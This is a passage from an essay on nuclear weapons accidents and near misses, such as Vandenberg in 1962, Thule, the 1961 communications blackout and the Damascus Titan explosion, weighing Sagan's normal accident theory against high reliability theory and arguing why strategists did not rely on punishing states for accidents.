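In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal seemed likely to fit high reliability theory, because the armed services had money, discipline and constant training, and their safety record appeared excellent. Since there had been no accidental wars to count, Sagan studied near-accidents, asking whether the backups had helped and whether the commands had learned anything.

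Sagan also added politics to Perrow's theory. In *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, he points out that some leaders of a hazardous organization may put safety first while others care more about output, promotion or the size of their unit. He thinks this helps explain why organizations build dangerous systems, and why they often learn little from accidents.

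### A missile test during the Cuban crisis

At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas, kept its test warhead because it was already scheduled for a test flight. Its crew launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October, without further orders from political leaders in Washington. Those leaders were closely following the Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know about the missiles at Vandenberg. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon quotes Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

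No one had broken a rule. The officers arming the nine missiles were following an alert plan, and the launch crew was following a test schedule, but nobody was responsible for comparing the two and considering how they might look to the Soviets. If Soviet intelligence had learned that the base was arming its missiles, it might have taken the next launch from there as the start of an attack.

The danger that morning was probably small. Krepon notes that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in 1962, so it would have had trouble detecting the launch in time to react. He also wondered whether the base commander had meant the launch as a signal to the Kremlin. If so, the launch is better evidence of weak civilian control than of hidden complexity.

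Later events support Sagan more strongly. According to *More Will Be Worse*, the military did not change the relevant procedures, and American commands repeated accident-prone operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a radar operator inserted a tape simulating an attack, and NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The officers in the control room discovered the mistake only when no explosion followed. Simulated data reached NORAD's live screens again in 1979.

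### The bomber over Thule

The United States built a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles, and SAC planned to launch its vulnerable bombers on warning. But if the station went silent, SAC could not tell a broken link from a nuclear strike on the radar. NORAD therefore installed bomb alarms there to report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted to be absolutely sure and to have its own means of finding out, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base to see whether an attack had begun. The B-52s used for this belonged to the airborne alert force, so they carried hydrogen bombs.

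SAC now had three kinds of evidence about Thule. In different events they would have looked roughly like this:

| Event | Radar link | Bomb alarm | B-52 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications fault | Dead | No explosion | Reports that the base is intact |
| Soviet nuclear attack on the base | Dead | Explosion | Silent, or reports an explosion |
| B-52 crash without a nuclear explosion | Working | No explosion | Silent |
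| B-52 crash with a nuclear explosion near the base | Probably dead | Explosion | Silent |

A crash that set off one of the bombs could therefore have looked just like a Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this possibility.

When one of the alert bombers crashed near the base in January 1968, the conventional explosives in its four bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. J. Jason Wentworth recalls that a late friend, who worked in the building where the bomb alarm's cable came ashore, said the aircraft had narrowly missed the building. Hitting it might have cut the alarm without any nuclear explosion. But this is a secondhand memory, and the usual accounts place the crash on the sea ice several miles from the runway.

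How close this came to disaster depends on the bombs and on SAC. The crash did not set off a nuclear explosion, which counts in favor of the engineers who had insisted on one-point safety. Even if a false report of an explosion had reached the president, he would still have had to be convinced that a war had begun. On a quiet day in January 1968, with American missiles safe in submarines, he would have had good reason to wait for more evidence.

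The same report would have been far more convincing during a crisis. The United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists. But Sagan found that SAC still planned to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in future crises, when a false signal would have been most dangerous.

SAC did not need to run this risk at all, because an aircraft without bombs could have watched the base equally well.

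### Backups that share a weakness

The patrol over Thule had already proved useful. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* recounts that on the night of 24 November 1961, SAC lost every link to NORAD and the early-warning radars at once. The links supposedly ran by independent routes, including commercial telephone lines, so SAC could explain the loss only as enemy action or a coincidental failure of all the lines. It alerted its bases across the country, and B-52 crews started their engines. SAC then reached the bomber near Thule by radio, and the bomber contacted the radar station.

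In fact all the lines passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Suppose there were five lines, each out of service one hour in a thousand. If their failures were unrelated, all five would be out together only one hour in 10^15, so an officer who believed they were unrelated would suspect an attack. But if the shared relay was out one hour in 100,000, a complete blackout would be ten billion times more likely than he thought. The hidden dependence on one relay removed the backups and made an ordinary fault look like an attack.

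The Thule patrol was a valuable backup because the bomber's radio was independent of the relay station, but the patrol also created a new way to receive a false signal. Redundancy can make an organization safer, but someone has to check what the backup shares with the system it supports and what dangers it adds.

Sagan thinks organizations handle backups badly because they add them for reasons other than safety. After an accident, leaders add them because they have to appear to be doing something. Extra systems also bring money, people and independence to the units that run them, as the Strategic Air Command's own monitor at Thule did.

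People are also less careful when they know there is a backup. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan explains that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The aircraft sat on runways at both ends of the trip for more than 24 hours without the special guards who normally protect nuclear weapons. The pilots did not know what they were carrying, so they would not have followed the nuclear procedures in an emergency.

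Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites. Additional guards can share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or make managers so confident that they take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these effects, including the shared weakness. Bunn, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that more guards might still bring a large benefit, and that such arguments show only that managers need to think carefully about how many to use. This is a fair limit on Sagan's case, because his examples show how backups can do harm but cannot establish how often they do more harm than good.

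### Authority given away in advance

Locks, two-person rules and multiple command posts slow down the use of a nuclear weapon. Feaver's always/never dilemma explains why governments sometimes removed such delays on purpose. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. This demand can conflict with the others. If only the president can order a launch, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing him, and the weapons would fail the "always" requirement.

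Eisenhower's answer was predelegation. His authorization of May 1957, which Feaver and Geers quote in their title, covered emergencies that left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. More detailed instructions followed in late 1959, and presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept them essentially unchanged. From a summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for Johnson in September 1964, the National Security Archive was able to describe the main terms:

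- Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or submarines about to fire.
- If Soviet forces attacked the United States, commanders had to make every effort to consult the president that was compatible with preserving their commands. If SAC's commander could not reach him, he was to order an attack on Soviet territory.
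- If Soviet forces attacked only American forces overseas, commanders who could not reach the president could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory.

Eisenhower was trying to keep a battle in Europe from automatically becoming a general war. He also worried that senior commanders would, without his approval, delegate their authority to use nuclear weapons to others, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe. The arrangements became less restrained over time. By October 1968, a plan called Furtherance provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

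Predelegation deters an enemy by reducing what it can expect to gain from killing the president, but only if the enemy suspects that commanders have authority to use nuclear weapons. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that they did, and he did not correct the record when Bundy advised him to make a statement. Feaver and Geers note that revealing some of the policy helps deterrence, but too much disclosure helps an enemy find a way around it.

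Predelegation weakened the "never" side because it had to work when nobody could reach the president. A commander needed everything required for a valid launch order, including any codes, so he could make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. A lock that only Washington could open would have prevented this, but it would have defeated the purpose of predelegation. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of it in 1976, and whether any remains is not public.

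These arrangements also made the system more tightly coupled. Eisenhower's instructions were still in effect during the blackout of November 1961. If SAC's commander had mistaken the dead lines for an attack and had also been unable to reach Kennedy, one communications failure could have provided both the evidence of war and the authority to respond. That would have taken worse luck and judgment than there were that night, but Perrow's theory is about this kind of connection between parts of a system that planners had considered separately.

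Iraq provides a later example. Before and during the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein gave senior officers advance authority to fire 25 missiles with biological warheads, along with 50 chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad, and they could treat the loss of all contact with the capital as evidence. On 28 January 1991, American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra. According to *More Will Be Worse*, the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether the United States had used a nuclear weapon. Iraq's officers did not fire, but governments with much better information than theirs had been unsure whether the explosion was nuclear.

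Blair thought the headquarters and communication lines were the weakest part of a nuclear force, so leaders felt pressure to act before they lost them. The Soviet government refused to give its generals advance authority, which Blair (2014) calls anathema to its centralized political culture. Instead, it dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" system to automate retaliation. It also followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. In trying to make sure they could retaliate, both governments gave up some of their protection against doing so by mistake.

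Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which political leaders keep the ability to fire nuclear weapons to themselves, from delegative control, in which they entrust it to commanders. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense policy, nuclear states have moved back and forth between the two.

### Luck or robustness

The obvious reply to Sagan is that no accidental nuclear war has happened. Waltz thought one was unlikely because governments have every incentive to look after their weapons. In a passage Sagan quotes, Waltz argues that governments will not want to risk retaliation for a warhead that accidentally strikes another country. On this view, the threat of retaliation makes a government careful in advance, even if it could not stop a particular accident.

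Sagan does not deny that governments have this interest, but he objects to Waltz's assumption that their armed forces will act on it. An officer at a missile base has his own orders, career and routines, and the government may not learn how he handles his weapons until something goes wrong.

Military discipline also supports high reliability theory. A nuclear command can screen its people, train them constantly and punish carelessness in ways that few private companies could. NORAD's changes after June 1980 look like the learning the theory predicts. Sagan himself concluded that the military had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

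*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which takes a systems approach to safety engineering, finds Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic. If complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, designers can try to reduce both. Sagan similarly wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with small arsenals, separated weapon components and warheads in civilian hands. A longer delay before firing would give people more time to notice an error.

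Tertrais (2017) goes further in *"On the brink"—really?*. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. By contrast, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas concludes that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions partly through luck, according to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*. His European research project developed a method for finding past incidents in which something outside anyone's control, such as a technical failure or a breach of protocol, prevented a disaster.

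The absence of an accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of one were 1%, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would still be 47%, compared with 93% if the yearly chance were 0.1%. Seventy-five years without an accidental nuclear war therefore only roughly doubles the odds in favor of the lower yearly risk over the higher one, even though the two differ by a factor of ten.

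Near misses are more informative, if researchers can tell how close each one came to disaster. Suppose only one safeguard remained in each of twenty incidents. If that safeguard failed half the time, the chance of surviving all twenty would be about one in a million. If it failed one time in ten, the chance would be 12%, and if it failed one time in a hundred, 82%. Surviving all twenty would therefore rule out a safeguard that fails half the time, but not one that fails one time in ten. The argument also depends on only one safeguard having remained, which Tertrais disputes.

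It would help to ask of every incident what stopped it, whether that safeguard was designed for the purpose, and how many others remained. At Goldsboro a safety switch worked, but on one bomb it was the only safeguard left. In Petrov's case, several command centers above him could still have caught the mistake. If safeguards built for the purpose usually stopped incidents early, Tertrais would be right to call the system robust, but if many incidents stopped because of an unusual officer or a favorable accident, Pelopidas would have the better case.

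A robust organization should repair the cause of a fault so that it doesn't recur. The test-tape error returned after seventeen years, which suggests that NORAD had not learned enough. Both readings can be partly right, since a lucky escape may make leaders more careful. Kalanyos argues in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that such experiences in the early 1980s shaped later decisions in both Washington and Moscow.

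Better evidence may come from outside the United States. Podvig wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), that he had collected what little is known about Soviet and Russian nuclear accidents in a working paper for a workshop that February. He thinks there is a good case that nuclear operations are prone to normal accidents, but Sagan's evidence was American, and a comparison would be valuable. If Soviet commands had very different rules and still had the same kinds of failures, that would support Perrow's emphasis on structure. Such a test is difficult because the record is thin. Bennett points out that governments have very strong incentives to hide close calls, and even how their launch procedures work.

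The dispute also continues among diplomats. IPS's *Los "sustos" nucleares demuestran que la disuasión no garantiza la paz* (2026) reports on a meeting in New York on 1 May 2026, held during a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Austrian disarmament official George-Wilhelm Gallhofer said there that the close calls showed deterrence had nearly failed several times. The researcher Yanliang Pan warned that people can trust automated systems too much, but added that the past close calls had occurred with humans in control. Keeping a person in charge is therefore not enough to prevent close calls like those of 1961 and 1980, when bomber crews started their engines.

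### Blame and concealment

Sagan thinks blame is one of the main reasons organizations fail to learn. After an accident, senior leaders have an incentive to find a lower-level operator at fault, because that clears the leaders of responsibility and firing an operator is usually cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can.

The explosion of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 shows how organizations limit nuclear safety. A 21-year-old repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, and fuel sprayed out. Strategic Air Command headquarters overruled the local commander's plan to open the silo and vent the vapor. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, then went in to try to stop the leak. When Livingston switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapor, and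 the explosion threw the nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo. Livingston died of his injuries. The Air Force said nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but Kennedy strongly disputed this.

Whoever was right about the fan, blaming Livingston drew attention away from the decision to keep the silo closed and from a design that let a dropped tool destroy a missile. But blame can slow learning without stopping it, particularly when an accident is too large to hide. The Air Force learned from Damascus and other accidents, which Sagan credits in *On the Brink* with helping to bring about the use of solid fuel, less sensitive explosives and better safety devices.

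Smaller violations are easier to cover up. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. When investigators looked into this serious breach of the safety rules after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep it from higher authorities. The threat of punishment had not prevented the violation, and it probably gave those involved a reason to hide it. The cover-up kept the government from learning that its safeguards against unauthorized use had failed.

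The same penalty can make officers more careful and also lead them to hide their mistakes. Suppose an officer receives a penalty of 1 for a mistake he reports and 5 for one he is caught hiding, and investigators discover one hidden mistake in ten. The expected penalty for hiding a mistake is then 0.5, so a self-interested officer keeps quiet. If the service doubles both penalties, the expected penalty for hiding a mistake rises to 1, which gives him more reason to avoid mistakes. But the penalty for reporting one rises to 2, so he still hides any he makes. If the service raises only the penalty for reported mistakes, hiding becomes even more attractive.

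Commanders may misread a drop in reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harsher penalties reduce the mistakes at a base from 100 a year to 80, while the share that crews report falls from 60% to 25%. Mistakes have fallen by only a fifth, but reports have fallen from 60 to 20, so the commander may conclude that his base is three times safer. He also knows much less about what is still going wrong.

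Rewards can distort information as well. In early 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran the plant's safety systems. *More Will Be Worse* reports that investigators concluded he had planted it himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

High reliability theory relies on organizations learning from near misses, which requires people to report them. Normal accident theorists doubt that organizations with conflicting interests will manage this. Both views suggest that commanders should make the expected penalty for reporting a mistake lower than for hiding it. In the example, they could cut the penalty for a reported mistake below 0.5 or raise the chance of discovering a hidden one above 20%. They could also raise the penalty for concealment above 10, but only so far if the original mistake may already end a career. By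 his own account, Petrov was reprimanded over his log after correctly reporting a false alarm.

Punishment works best on conduct that others can see, such as leaving a weapon unguarded, and on deliberate violations by people who expect to be caught. But an honest mistake may be known only to the person who made it. If the command responds mildly and predictably to prompt reports, that person has less reason to hide the mistake, and the command has a chance to fix the cause before someone else repeats it.

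## Why strategists did not rely on punishing accidents

A military command can court-martial a careless officer, and a government could in principle threaten another government in the same way, promising to punish it if one of its weapons exploded or went astray. American strategists wrote a good deal about accidents in the 1950s and 1960s, but they put their hopes mainly in other remedies. The argument for doing so has four premises:

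- A threat of punishment works only by changing somebody's decision.
- Nobody decides to have an accident, and someone who fires a weapon without authority is not the government that the threat addresses.
- Governments do have decisions to make after an accident. A threat can influence those decisions, but it can also frighten a government into attacking first.
- Governments decide before an accident how much to spend on safety. Threatening to punish them for the result would usually add little to their existing reasons for care, or would do harm.

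Strategists stated the first three premises openly at the time. The premise about safety spending is largely a reconstruction, because those who mentioned it were usually writing about something else.

### What a threat cannot reach

Iklé's remark that deterrence "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman" dates from well after the Cold War. It appeared in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima* (Iklé 2005), a Wall Street Journal piece for the sixtieth anniversary of the bombing. He credited six decades without a nuclear attack partly to deterrence and partly to "providence". He was also arguing for missile defense, which could help against a missile fired by accident, so he had a reason to stress the limits of deterrence.

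But Iklé had made much the same point during the Cold War, in a January 1973 essay in Foreign Affairs. Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011) reprints its main passages. Iklé cited a 1955 speech in which Winston Churchill admitted that the deterrent "does not cover the case of lunatics" or of a dictator in Hitler's final state of mind. Churchill called this "a blank", and Iklé complained that strategists were ignoring it. Iklé's remedies included missile defenses and giving up prompt retaliation, because a slower response would leave time to catch mistakes.

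Albert Wohlstetter, whose work on vulnerable bomber bases had made him one of the best-known nuclear strategists, wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that "a deterrent strategy is aimed at a rational enemy." He added that the alertness and dispersal needed to deter such an enemy would raise the risk of an unintended war. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes as an authoritative statement of American policy, likewise spoke of deterring "any deliberate attack".

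Wohlstetter's example of a good safeguard was the "fail-safe" procedure for SAC's bombers. Bombers that took off on an ambiguous warning would turn back unless they received an order to continue. The alternative was to let them continue unless someone recalled them. Suppose that 500 bombers take off and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing the recall because its radio fails. The chance that at least one flies on to its target is about 39% for a single false alarm and 92% over five. Under the fail-safe rule, the same radio failures would keep an average of half a bomber out of a real attack. Threatening to punish Moscow or Washington for an accident would not have made the radios more reliable.

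### Accidents and decisions

Schelling did not dispute that accidents would happen, but he objected to treating accidental war as outside deterrence. If it takes a decision to turn an accident into a war, governments have to influence that decision as well as prevent accidents. He concluded that it was better to consider accidental war "as the deterrence problem, not a separate one".

According to Schelling, an accident or false alarm can change what a leader expects to happen if he does nothing. In ordinary times he expects peace, so war only has to look worse than peace to deter him. After an accident or false alarm he may expect the other side to attack, so starting a war has to look worse than the war he fears. Schelling thought this put an added burden on deterrence, because striking first must never seem like prudent insurance.

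Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader expects to lose 60 if he starts a war, 100 if his rival strikes first and nothing if neither attacks. After an accident, he thinks there is a 70% chance that his rival will strike. His expected loss from waiting is 70, so attacking looks like the cautious choice. If his rival's missiles were better protected, he might lose 90 by starting a war, and he would wait. But if he would still lose 60 by starting a war, and his rival had bought weapons suited to striking first, so that he would lose 200 if struck, he would attack whenever he thought the chance of a strike was above 30%.

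More destructive power does not always deter, because fear of retaliation restrains a leader from attacking, but fear of being attacked first pushes him to hurry. Schelling saw that many military measures increase both fears. He also thought an accident could hardly lead to full-scale war unless there was a large advantage in striking first and each side knew the other was thinking about that advantage.

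Iklé and Schelling were mostly answering different questions. A bomb exploding at Goldsboro would have killed people whatever anyone had threatened, which is Iklé's point. Schelling's argument applies to the next step, when Washington would have had to decide whether the explosion was a Soviet attack. His argument still leaves the gap Churchill called a "blank", because it assumes a leader who can compare two losses, and a madman may not do that.

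A 1962 article in New Left Review agreed with Schelling's diagnosis but was less confident than he was. It argued that the danger came more from fallible human judgment than from defective weapons, and that deterrence theory lost one of its main supports if provocative accidents were likely to multiply. The article opens with a New York Times report on the blackout of November 1961, when SAC lost its links to the warning radars. General Power told the newspaper that he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure. This slightly favors Schelling, since Power had a frightening signal during the Berlin crisis and still took time to check it. But the evidence comes from a single night, and a different commander might have judged otherwise.

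### Making it safe to wait

Schelling's first remedy was forces that could survive an attack. A leader who has them can wait, and a rival who knows this has less reason to expect a hasty attack and so can wait too.

This led Schelling to separate systems prone to accidents from systems prone to accidental war. He granted for the sake of argument that bombers on airborne alert would have more accidents than bombers on the ground. But if part of the force was safely in the air, a president would be under less pressure to act on an ambiguous warning, so the patrols might still make war less likely. The argument was sound within its limits, but the accidents were serious. Within five months of its publication, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Goldsboro, and another crashed at Thule in 1968. Missile submarines eventually offered the same protection without flying hydrogen bombs over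 any country's territory.

He was also wary of assuming that fewer weapons would mean fewer dangerous accidents. A small force that an enemy could easily destroy would make both sides jumpy. He pointed out that accidents "can be reduced by spending more money", for example on better communications and command procedures.

Schelling also proposed reassurance as a remedy. After an accident, one government could tell the other what had happened and ask it not to act. It could also say that it knew the event was an accident, so the other side would not have to guess its interpretation. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 later made part of this a duty. Schelling cited a February 1960 speech in which Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested that observers could help each side verify in a crisis that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. He also noted that observers might help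 an enemy find its targets or learn when weapons were out of order.

Schelling's most original proposal in the article was "synchronized relaxation". Suppose both countries have gone on full alert after an accident and now realize it was one. Each is fairly safe while the alert lasts, but whichever stands down first is exposed to an opponent that is still ready to attack. Staying on alert is also dangerous, because crews are tired, accidents are more likely and everyone is inclined to read them as hostile. The two governments therefore need to step down together, on a schedule that each has thought about in advance. For a few days, they might accept inspections that neither would tolerate in normal times, such as letting the other's observers watch crews unload aircraft at a bomber base.

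He also imagined a crisis so severe that neither side could trust the old balance afterward. Governments might then want arms control within days, and he thought they should have plans and inspectors ready.

If war began anyway, Schelling expected leaders who knew it had started by mistake to feel less vengeful and to care more about stopping it than about punishing anyone. He therefore wanted forces that could respond in measured steps and hold something back as a threat. He admitted that this might weaken deterrence, because an attacker might expect war to do it less damage. But he thought a rival frightened by an accident needed to believe that the response would be careful, because a rival certain of instant and total punishment would have little reason to wait and see.

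### A threat aimed at the safety budget

An accident leads to later decisions, but it also follows from earlier ones, such as whether a government flies bombers with live weapons, when it fits locks and how much it spends on testing. A strict-liability threat is a threat to punish a state for an outcome whether or not its government intended it. The same legal principle applies to people who keep tigers or store explosives, who may have to pay for the damage however careful they were. Even when a tiger escapes by accident, its keeper decided how strong to make the cage.

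The best argument for punishing accidents is that a government would consider the penalty when setting its safety budget, even though nobody chooses an accident. Schelling made half of this argument when he wrote that spending can reduce accidents, but he did not propose a penalty for spending too little. In Nonproliferation Review (2005), Anders Corr proposed one for cases of stolen bomb material, under what he called a "negligence doctrine".

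How much the threat adds depends on what the state would lose anyway. Suppose that extra care would cut the yearly risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The value of that care to the government is

0.005 × (its own loss from an accident + the penalty).

| Own loss from an accident | Value of care with no penalty | Value of care with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

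The penalty raises the value of care by a tenth for a state that would lose 1,000. It changes that state's decision only for precautions that cost between 5 and 5.5 a year, and the government already has good reason to buy anything cheaper. The same penalty makes care eleven times as valuable for a state that would lose only 10.

These figures assume that the punishment is certain. If the government sees only a one-in-ten chance that its rival will carry out the threat, a penalty of 100 counts as 10. The value of care then rises from 5 to 5.05 in one case and from 0.05 to 0.10 in the other.

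### Governments that already have the most to lose

Nuclear powers already had reason to prevent accidents, whether or not anyone had announced a penalty for them. Most accidents would happen near the owner's own people, bases or weapons, and a rival could mistake one for an attack and retaliate. Wohlstetter's RAND paper argued that when both powers have protected forces able to strike back, each has "every inducement" to reduce the chance of an accidental war. Waltz later relied on the same incentive. Global Security Review makes a similar point about stolen nuclear material, since terrorists would most likely use it near the facility that lost it. This objection to relying on punishment was in print at the time, at least in outline, and corresponds to the top row of the table.

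But the harm from an accident does not always fall on the weapon's owner. India's stray missile damaged houses in Pakistan. The American bomber that crashed near Thule scattered plutonium over Greenland, and an American bomb burned in Morocco. In such cases the owner's loss may be closer to 10 than to 1,000, unless the accident leads to war.

Sagan answered Waltz that the people who run the weapons have incentives of their own. That also weakens the case for relying on punishment to prevent accidents. If fear of losing a city did not stop officers from delaying the installation of safer switches, a further threat from Moscow probably would not have either, because it would have had to work through the same government and budget.

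Accidents also create pressure for reform without any outside penalty. Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, expected that each small war or accident in a world of many nuclear states would push governments to correct the system that had allowed it. The Thule crash led the United States to end its airborne alert, though the Goldsboro crash seven years earlier had not.

### Carrying out the threat

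Punishing an accident cannot undo it, and a military punishment may start the war that everyone wanted to avoid. Strategists came close to saying this at the time. Bernard Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND study of the mid-1960s, argued that the response to a deliberate attack should be "radically different" from the response to a conflict that grew out of an accident. Schelling also expected leaders to feel less vengeful after a mistake. If a state will probably have second thoughts about punishing an accident, its rival can guess this, which makes the threat a weaker deterrent even before an accident happens.

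One solution would be to make the punishment automatic. Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine that would destroy the world without any further human decision, to explore the limits of deterrence. According to the Hudson Institute, he said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive and cheap, but also controllable and not prone to accidents. Automatic punishment for accidents would be inexorable but less controllable, and a faulty sensor could set it off.

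The threat to punish accidents could do the most damage in the minutes after one. In the earlier example, a leader would attack if he thought the chance of being struck was above 60%. Suppose his own missile has just gone astray. If his rival has threatened to punish accidents by force, he may put that chance at 70% instead of the 30% he would otherwise estimate, and attacking first would look better than waiting. The threat was meant to make him careful when he set a budget a year earlier, but after the accident it works against every measure Schelling proposed for keeping him calm.

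Punishing an accident severely also leaves little further punishment to threaten. A government that expects to suffer as much for one stray missile as for a full attack has less reason to stop after the first.

In the novel *Fail-Safe*, also from 1962, American bombers attack Russia by mistake, and the president agrees to sacrifice New York to keep the war from spreading. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a survey of nuclear fiction, Brians finds this resolution the least persuasive part of the novel. The sacrifice is a strange punishment because the guilty side inflicts it on itself. Its purpose is to convince the Soviet Union that the attack was an accident, and nobody in the story expects it to make bombers' radios more reliable.

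A defender of strict liability can answer that penalties need not be military. A state could owe compensation, lose access to technology or face trade sanctions, none of which would make its leaders fear an immediate strike. This is a good answer to the danger of war, but smaller penalties also deter less. A certain penalty of 10 deters no more than a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 100. Compensation would matter mainly to states whose own losses are small, which is where the first objection was weakest.

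### Fear of reporting

Officers hide mistakes when they expect to be punished for reporting them, and governments may do the same. This objection to punishing accidents is a reconstruction, since the documents don't show Cold War strategists making it. The closest they come is the 1971 agreement, which contains no penalties.

Suppose that prompt notification cuts the chance that an accident turns into a war from 10% to 1%. If governments always report their accidents, the chance is 1%. If fear of punishment makes them stay silent in a third of cases, it becomes

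2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 10% = 4%.

The penalty would also prevent some accidents. Suppose it worked very well and halved the yearly risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The yearly chance of an accidental war would still double, from 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, to 0.5% × 4%, or one in 5,000. With these figures, silence after one accident in nine would be enough to cancel the reduction in war risk from having fewer accidents. Fewer accidents would still be worth having for the lives saved directly, but the penalty would increase the risk of catastrophe.

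The size of the effect depends on what a government can hide. It cannot hide a missile that is already on a rival's radar, although it can delay or falsify its explanation. It can more easily hide a fire in a bunker, a missing warhead or a launch system flaw that its rival might also have. Early disclosure of such problems is valuable because it comes before anyone is frightened.

It is hard to find clear cases of a government hiding a nuclear accident from a rival because it feared punishment. That is weak evidence against the objection, because successful concealment leaves no public record. Governments also keep quiet for other reasons, such as the confusion after the BrahMos launch or the Soviet habit of secrecy. These reasons were already strong, and a penalty would have added another.

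A closer parallel comes from efforts to keep bomb material away from terrorists. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi (2008) considered how to encourage states to guard against an accidental transfer as well as how to deter a deliberate one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he agreed that the world must hold states accountable for their stockpiles, but thought it was largely a mistake to do this with variations on Cold War deterrence. Much of preventing theft involves helping other governments secure their weapons and materials, and a government that expects retaliation for poor security has less reason to reveal its weaknesses to foreign engineers.

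Even ordinary liability can obstruct safety work. Speice's *Negligence and nuclear nonproliferation* treats the liability terms of American agreements with Russia as a barrier to programs meant to reduce nuclear dangers there. The prospect of military punishment would presumably obstruct such work even more.

A sensible military command punishes its officers more heavily for concealing an accident than for the accident itself, but this is harder to do between states. A command can send investigators onto its own base, question the crew and compare the logs. A rival government usually has to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and whatever the other side chooses to disclose, so it may be unlikely to discover a hidden accident. And if the penalty for a reported accident is still large, governments still have a reason to hide one.

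### Accident or attack

Strict liability's one real advantage over ordinary deterrence is that the punisher does not have to prove intent. If accidents always went unpunished, an attacker could fire one missile to test a rival's defenses and call it a malfunction. Pakistani commentators suspected something like this in 2022.

But a single penalty for both cases is hard to set. A penalty severe enough to deter a deliberate strike is far out of proportion to a technician's error, while a government that badly wants to destroy something may be willing to accept a penalty mild enough to suit the error. Brodie's two kinds of response avoid this problem, but they require someone to find out whether the strike was deliberate.

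In 1962 Kahn also worried about what he called "arranged accidents", in which a large power would fake the firing of a nuclear missile by a small one and use the incident to justify an ultimatum or even to disarm the small power by force. He thought that if the staging was good enough, many people would applaud the punishment of such an irresponsible country. A rule of punishing accidents would make this trick easier, because the accuser would not have to invent a motive for the small state. Kahn also pictured two cities destroyed by missiles from unidentified submarines. If one country was the obvious suspect, another could attack more safely, knowing that the suspect would get the blame.

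Scientists can try to trace nuclear material to the state that made it, which Levi discusses as a way to assign responsibility. But the material's origin does not show whether officials handed it over or thieves took it. For missiles, the number fired and the target are often more informative about intent.

A government that wants to impose a fine can also spend months on an inquiry, hearing the other side and examining the wreckage, while one that has promised a military response is under pressure to act when the evidence is weakest. The difficulty of telling accidents from attacks is therefore a strong objection to quick punishment but a much weaker one to compensation.

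### Punishers with accidents of their own

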